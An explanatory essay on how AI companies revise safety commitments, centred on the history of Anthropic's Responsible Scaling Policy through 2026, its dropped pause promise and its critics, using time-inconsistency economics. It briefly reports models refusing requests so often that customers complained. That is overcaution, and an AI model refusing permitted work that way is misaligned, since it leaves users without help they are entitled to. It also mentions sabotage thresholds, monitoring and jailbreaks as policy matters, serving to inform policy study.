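# How AI companies can revise safety commitments and still be believed

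## Safety commitments, credibility and time inconsistency

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published promises about how they will handle models that could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. In the best-known case, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Some people in the field now think the early promises were badly designed, while others think companies backed out once the promises became a burden. Economists have studied the same dispute for half a century, mostly in the context of governments and central banks.

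A commitment is a public statement that a company will act in a certain way later, even if doing so then puts it at a disadvantage. It is credible to the extent that others expect the company to keep it despite the disadvantage. This condition matters because even a careless company will keep a promise that has no downside.

### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Companies make most of these promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on testing their most capable models for severe risks and on the safeguards those models require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)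 counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Eight name conditions under which the company would halt development.

All twelve frameworks also include provisions for updating them, so revising a framework by publishing a change to its rules is different from breaking rules still in force. Anthropic's framework had reached its ninth version by July 2026, according to the list in METR's *Published company policies*.

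The if-then commitment is at the core of most frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, the model can act as an expert adviser on weapons. It could give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which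 in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Real frameworks are looser. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, as METR reproduces it, applies when a model gives people with only a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The strength of this commitment depends largely on what OpenAI decides is sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a plainer rule from the Abu Dhabi company G42: if G42 cannot reach the necessary level of security, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

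Finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold is hard. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody could run it responsibly. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that fails them is far from the threshold. That reasoning no longer applies once models pass. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that further testing could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Until about then, developers' safety commitments had required little beyond testing.

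### Whose credibility, and with whom

People can believe or doubt a single promise, the company that made it, or voluntary promises in general. Someone may doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused and still expect it to publish the risk assessments it has promised. People can also distrust a company without much regard to any particular promise. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement in which scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders attacked the gap they saw between the company's overall safety branding and its race to build AI that improves itself.

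The best evidence on how well companies keep voluntary commitments in practice comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which graded sixteen companies on the eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, and early signatories tended to do better. The scores seem too varied to show that voluntary commitments in general work or fail, yet a legislator deciding whether to rely on them still has to judge them more or less as a group.

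Employees make career decisions based on a company's promises. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough, and that most early hires came from the AI safety community. According to The State of AI, researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September and by November was addressing protesters outside the company's headquarters.

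Companies use their rivals' safety promises to judge how careful they can be without falling behind. Karnofsky hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards, and Anthropic describes its own strategy in the same words. Standards can also fall through competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. It therefore matters a great deal whether a promise is a unilateral commitment, which binds a company whatever its competitors do. For measures that are burdensome and ineffective when one company takes them alone, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety practices, instead recommends a conditional promise to act once the company has assurance that all the other leading laboratories will too.

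Governments can treat companies' promises as a trial run for regulation, which was one of Karnofsky's main arguments for them, or as a reason to delay it. California's Senate Bill 53 falls in between. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them set their own thresholds.

Corporate buyers may well prefer a cautious supplier, but caution also makes the product less useful to them. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that by September 2026 Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about how often the models refused requests. Keeping to a principle can also lose a company sales. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human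 extinction*, Nolan (2026) describes how the company then had to warn investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

The law protects investors from misleading statements more strongly than it protects the public, since a misleading prospectus exposes a company to liability. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the brand and considered a failure of the company's AI agents a real investment risk, through legal liability or lost trust among business customers. But a promise to pause also threatens revenue, so dropping it may relieve investors and lead employees who joined because of it to look for other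 jobs.

### Time inconsistency

A promise can fail even when the person making it is sincere. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it won't build dams or levees to protect anyone who does. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away, and the government would never have to refuse anyone protection. But people can predict that once families live there, the sensible choice for the government will be to protect them. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

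Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce today but its author will later prefer to abandon it, even with the same aims and information. In Kydland and Prescott's model, this problem arises even for a government that knows the effects of its actions and always wants the same things. By the time the government acts, other people have already made their decisions, and nothing forces it to consider how their expectations of its choice affected those decisions. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everybody copy it, but inventors who expect that will invent less.

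Experience makes the problem worse, because people have seen governments bail out flood victims before. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* concludes that a promise of no bailouts this time may not be credible without a binding rule. A law against building in the flood plain would be enough.

A promise to pause AI development has a similar shape. The company collects the benefits early, when researchers join and legislators perhaps decide to wait. The bill comes years later, with a model ready to sell and the safeguards unfinished, and by then the promise has done most of its work. The parallel is imperfect, since the government that builds levees is at least helping the people who ignored its warning, whereas a company that skips a pause keeps the revenue and leaves much of the risk with others. That is an ordinary conflict of interest, and it makes the temptation stronger. (Later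 economists built formal models of how far concern for reputation can hold such temptation in check.)

Changing a commitment because of new information is different from time inconsistency, though the two can look identical from outside. Suppose the government learns, after its announcement, that the river has shifted course and the plain no longer floods. It is then right to drop the warning. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the people making the commitment would have wanted at the time if they had known what would happen later. If the government had known the river would move, it would have agreed in advance to let people build. If it had known only that some people would build anyway, it would have insisted on holding firm, because it made the announcement for exactly that situation.

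Uncertainty alone does not force anyone to break a plan, because a plan can include different responses to different findings. If-then commitments already work this way. Some frameworks can go further with an escape clause, which specifies in advance when the company may set the commitment aside. Karnofsky suggested one for when a developer not bound by the commitments comes close to building more capable models.

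### Ill-posed commitments

Companies should drop some commitments because they are ill-posed, meaning that nobody can carry them out, nobody can measure them, or keeping them would not serve their purpose.

All of these faults are plausible in AI, though not equally. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody knew how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything, so a company that promised such a safeguard by a fixed date might have promised the impossible. A company that broke a promise to pause until the safeguard existed would have less of an excuse, because it can always stop. Measurement is a more serious worry. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out fully that a model has a dangerous capability, and a threshold gives a company little guidance if no test can show that a model is below it. A pause may also fail in its purpose, because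 if one careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones may take the lead and the danger may fall very little.

A company cannot prove that its promise was badly drafted just by saying so. A company that made an honest drafting mistake will say this, but a company that merely found the promise burdensome has every reason to say it too. The company also holds most of the evidence that could test the claim, including its unpublished test results. Even a proven flaw does not show why the company revised the promise, since a company may accept a badly drafted promise until it begins to restrict what the company can do.

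Observers disagree about Anthropic's 2026 revision. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, treat it as the policy's most significant update so far. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees a company dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, a report carried by the institute. Earlier writing doesn't settle whether the explanation is innocent either. In a 2024 primer, Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of the day "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two", and that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

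### Inflation targets and expectations

Central banks have faced the same suspicion for decades, and economists can measure how much people believe them. A central bank influences how fast prices rise, mainly through interest rates. Many central banks now publish an inflation target, a rate of price increase they commit to aim for. The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank both target 2% a year.

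The target works largely through inflation expectations. Firms and unions fix wages and prices months or years ahead, and if they expect 2% inflation they build it into their contracts, which helps to bring it about. The bank then has a reason to abandon the target, as in the flood plain example. Once contracts assume 2%, it can lower unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster, since labour becomes cheaper in real terms. Workers and firms see this coming and write higher inflation into their contracts from the start. Unless people believe the bank will keep to its target, the economy in Kydland and Prescott's model ends up with excessive inflation and no less unemployment than it would have had with stable prices.

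Economists measure the belief in two main ways. They survey households, firms or professional forecasters about the inflation they expect over the next year or the next ten. Where governments sell both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, economists also compare the two yields. The gap is roughly the inflation investors expect. If a ten-year ordinary bond yields 4.3% and a ten-year inflation-linked bond yields 2%, investors expect inflation of about 2.3% a year. The estimate is rough because investors also want compensation for the risk that their forecast is wrong, and because inflation-linked bonds can be harder to sell.

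Long-range inflation expectations are the most useful for judging a central bank's credibility. If prices are rising by 6% this year and people still expect 2% inflation a decade from now, they believe the bank will bring inflation back to its target, even if that means a recession. Economists can also check whether those expectations moved when a bank changed its rules. No comparably detailed data track whether people expect an AI company to keep a safety promise, so anyone judging a revised framework must rely on cruder signs, such as who resigns over it and what the company does the next time a safeguard is late.

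## How Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause

Anthropic included its promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. That version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set required safeguards for each level. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. The policy described in some detail the safeguards that more dangerous ASL-3 models would need, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If Anthropic became able to build larger models before it could meet the safeguards for their level, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

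Version 1.0 allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. If AI could help with the defence, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as it could. An ordinary rival with weaker safeguards would not have justified the exception.

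The first version also bound Anthropic to a strict testing routine. The company had to run full evaluations every three months, set aside 1% of compute to draw out a model's full abilities, and keep a sixfold compute margin between the models it tested and the next danger level. It promised to have the tests for ASL-4 ready by the time it developed an ASL-3 model, and so on for each higher level.

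Anthropic did not fully follow the routine. In its review of the policy's first year, it reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, that some of them lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and the company needed a better way to track its compliance.

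### The competitor clause and the 2025 amendments

Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened much of the detail. It now had to run full evaluations every six months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It had to argue that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, rather than run tests fixed in advance. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. A model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically under version 1.0, but now led only to more testing and faster preparation.

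Anthropic also widened the exception. In a footnote, it wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger in that case. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote required neither a rogue state nor an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments before acting.

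Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the most detailed pause provision. It applies when a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not yet ready. Anthropic would first look for a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a dangerous subject or storing its weights on an isolated network. If no substitute worked, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one in its place or, if the risk was theft of the weights, delete them. In the meantime, it would not train any model of equal or greater capability. If a model was found to have reached that level during training, the company would pause the training until it had met the ASL-3 standard for security. It would not have to wait for the safeguards against misuse by customers, because those mattered only after deployment. Anthropic expected that it would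 rarely need to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

Anthropic amended the policy twice in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1, of 31 March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the AI research threshold in two. It also dropped the promise to have the next level's tests ready in advance. Anthropic said that models do not develop dangerous abilities in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

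Version 2.2, of 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already exempted Anthropic from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals, than through theft by one of a relatively small number of employees.

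Later that month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution. It had not established that a model had passed the threshold, but the policy required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was safely below it.

After that, the detailed pause provision had little left to apply to, because Anthropic now had the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised to wait for. Above ASL-3, the policy only implied a promise to pause. It opened with a general commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for any higher threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic had published only a sketch of ASL-4, which would require security measures that could stop state-level attackers from stealing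 the weights.

Anthropic's models were getting closer to the higher thresholds. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of the two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous version.

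### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The old one had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of its competitors, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

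Anthropic removed the unilateral provisions for pausing training, withdrawing models and deleting weights. It also dropped the drills to prepare for a pause and the promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It kept the ASL labels for safeguards already in use but stopped using them to define future requirements, because it had found lists of specific controls too rigid. Future safeguards would instead depend on whether a developer could make a strong argument that its systems were safe. The two weapons thresholds no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, only chemical and biological ones.

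The table gives the four thresholds in version 3.0, with Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for every developer at the frontier.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
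| Significantly helps expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, strong enough to hold against well-resourced attackers |
| Has the access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on abilities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
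| Automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test models' alignment, and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument that holds even against leading states and the company's own insiders, including its chief executive |

Anthropic expected to meet the industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, though it gave no guarantee. It made no such forecast for new weapons. For automated research, it expected to lead the industry in reducing risk but would not promise any particular level of safety. For both new weapons and automated research, the recommendations also call for security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Anthropic's own plans do not include this standard.

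Anthropic kept some of its procedural promises. It must still protect staff who report violations, commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its procedures, and employ a Responsible Scaling Officer to run the policy. It may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

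### The AI research threshold

Anthropic went on to meet the threshold for automated research within the year. Version 2.2 had contained two tests for it. The first, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk that its models would pursue goals of their own. The second, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, required at least ASL-4 security.

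Anthropic had defined the acceleration numerically. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. This was the product of a 4.2-fold yearly gain from greater computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from more efficient algorithms, and a roughly 3-fold gain from improvements made after the main training run. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such growth, an increase of 35 squared or about 1,000-fold, took place in one year, or if Anthropic projected that it would.

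Version 3.0 removed the entry-level researcher test. It kept the acceleration test but dropped the formula, so the threshold now applied when Anthropic determined that a model could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. That is harder to do if progress also depends on computing power, since researchers don't get more of it by working faster.

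The consequences of crossing the threshold changed more than its definition did. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model that crossed it without security strong enough to stop state-level thieves, unless it invoked the competitor clause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to carry out the plans in the last row of the table, but could keep training while it did so.

### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and the appendix on competitors

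Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals and "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. It also promised to try not to weaken goals merely because it had missed them. One goal in the first Roadmap was a method for attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report flaws through its bug bounty programme.

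A Risk Report is a public assessment of the overall risk from Anthropic's models, due every three to six months. It must cover every model the company has released and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. Anthropic must describe the evidence and its safeguards, assess whether it is following its own recommendations to the industry, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must keep to the safeguards it has described or disclose any changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether the company can go ahead.

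The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, one that meets the AI research threshold, and the public version is significantly redacted, meaning that it leaves out so much that an independent researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. When Anthropic adopted the policy, it said none of its models yet required such a review, though it had begun trial runs.

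Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, which it describes in an appendix on competitors. It will delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument that Anthropic cannot yet match. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily slow down.

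Neither promise of delay applies if a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards. Anthropic may then justify continuing partly by arguing that its models add little to the existing danger. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. When the risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In 2023 Anthropic had a general duty to pause, which an emergency exception could suspend. By 2026 the duty itself applied only in the two situations that the appendix describes.

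### Anthropic's stated reasons

In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic argued that pausing alone could backfire by letting the least careful developers set the pace. It acknowledged that it was preparing for a situation that had not yet arisen.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) described what had gone wrong with the capability thresholds. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time one ends. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly on safety and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

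The safeguards for higher levels might also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report, according to which the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but it considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy. By its own account, the old rules had worked in some respects. They had led it to develop better filters against biological misuse, and the ASL-3 safeguards had proved affordable. Karnofsky has defended the change in much more detail, and critics have attacked both the reasoning and the timing.

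### From April to November 2026

Anthropic updated the Roadmap on 2 April, after reaching two of its goals. It had launched its experimental security projects, so it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for each. It had also finished an internal report on how changing the way it kept user data might improve its safeguards. Version 3.1 of the policy, issued the same day, clarified the AI research threshold and added a statement that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic said this had also been true under version 3.0.

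Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for updates on individual models between Risk Reports. None of the changes Anthropic logged that spring restored a unilateral duty to pause. By July, METR's list of company policies included one further version.

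In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears*, 2026). He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's; that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of development together; and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators, whether or not other companies followed, but did not promise to slow down alone.

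On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold then covered both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the required acceleration from current models. Earlier that month, METR had estimated that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

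Version 2.2 had also counted projected acceleration, but it measured this by growth in effective compute, so the same evidence might not have led to the same finding. If it had, Version 2.2 would have required ASL-4 security before Anthropic trained or deployed a model at that level, again subject to the competitor clause. The rules adopted in February required further safety work and an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report.

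### The delays announced on 30 November

Twenty days after that disclosure, Anthropic was holding back models anyway. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic had done in the same spirit. He called these actions "voluntary and unilateral" first steps, which it hoped to formalize over time.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, fell short of what Anthropic thought its more capable models needed. The policy's closest written requirement is the plan to maintain ASL-3 protections, which calls for classifiers at least as robust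 as Anthropic's first generation of them. Amodei was describing a higher standard than this fixed minimum, and he did not suggest that the classifiers had fallen below the minimum.

Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Version 3.0 requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of finding that an internal model is dangerous enough to need one, but it does not require employees to wait before using the model.

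The longest delay was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Amodei, no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

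This comes closest to the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, but the promises in the appendix on competitors do not appear to have required it. Anthropic was using the freedom it had spelled out in April. One of those promises depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The other depends on strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that their systems are safe, and Amodei did not claim to have that evidence.

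The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. No published rule had set how many people should move. Of the actions in the essay, only bringing in embedded evaluators fulfilled an earlier public promise that plainly required it, made in September.

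Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. He presented the wait as a small first step against full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. Amodei, who recommends 60 to 90 days, left open the possibility of lengthening it. No earlier commitment required such a wait, but outsiders can now hold Anthropic to the one it announced.

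He still considered it "infeasible and undesirable" to halt AI development altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also thought developers could build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about that.

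## The view that loosening a commitment costs credibility

Most critics of Anthropic's February 2026 revision don't argue that the company should have kept its promise to pause no matter what. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thinks that Anthropic broke a promise and that people should hold it to account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes much the same position in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the fullest statement of the critics' case. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly, which he considers more honest than quietly dropping the promise just before a launch, but he thinks breaking a promise does damage even when there is a good reason for it.

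People who believed a company's old promise have reason to trust its new ones less. Zvi expects the damage to spread, making it harder for companies and governments to rely on one another's word. When Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that the new policy committed the company to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word "committed". He said Anthropic had just gone to some trouble to explain that its policy was not that kind of promise, so that nobody could later accuse it of breaking one. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", but Zvi would accept only "intending".

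### Reliance on the promise

A broken promise does the most harm to people who have acted on it, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argued to Thomas in an exchange that Zvi reproduces. He said Anthropic had used the policy to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the policy had also helped attract safety-minded investors.

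People who relied on a commitment cannot easily reverse what they did if the company later loosens it. A researcher who turned down another job because Anthropic had committed to pause can resign, but she cannot take back her work on the models. A legislator who held off on regulation because companies seemed to be restraining themselves may no longer have the political support to pass it.

Thomas conceded that the RSP had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more, and he regretted any part he had played. He disagreed about regulation. Anthropic had meant to show that if-then commitments worked, so that governments could write them into law. He thought this had failed because political will faded, other companies adopted the idea only to a limited extent, and precise thresholds proved extremely hard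 to set years in advance. He counted this last discovery as a partial success, since a voluntary trial had exposed the problem before governments wrote such thresholds into law. He would not discuss fundraising, except to ask whether Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind an early investment round that came well before the policy.

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, was more sceptical. He accepted there was probably some truth in the complaint, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had changed their plans as a result.

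Thomas's admission answers Karnofsky on recruitment, at least roughly. The claim about regulation is weaker, since nobody in the exchange named a law that a government had abandoned because Anthropic had promised to pause. Zvi credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and notes that California and New York then adopted the idea in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The promise may have prevented a stricter law, but it also helped to produce the existing ones.

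### What staff said about it

In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, or for how long. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment from the policy's second page and accused the critic of laziness. According to Zvi, Hubinger also saw a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and by April 2026 the market's probability was roughly zero.

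Habryka says such exchanges were routine. By his account, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. These are one man's recollections of private conversations, but careful readers of the policy understood it similarly. Williams and Freund, for instance, describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

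The company's press office also stressed how firm the policy was. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the publication Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson disputed that the company could update the policy at any time, and noted that changes needed board approval. The board did approve version 3.0. But the procedure only required agreement inside the company, and outsiders had no way to block a change.

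After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and had never claimed that they would not move. Thomas agreed that critics had taken the comment out of context. This defence fits the comment's literal wording but works less well in the context of the conversation, because the critic wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop, and the company's freedom to rewrite the conditions was an important part of the answer.

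Anthropic's defenders have mostly conceded the general charge. Thomas wrote that the text of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this was poor judgement, his own included, and deserved criticism. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had always described the policy in weaker terms. That clears Karnofsky of inconsistency, but a job applicant in 2023 was more likely to hear the stronger description from someone already at Anthropic, which Karnofsky had not yet joined.

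### The earlier impression about the frontier

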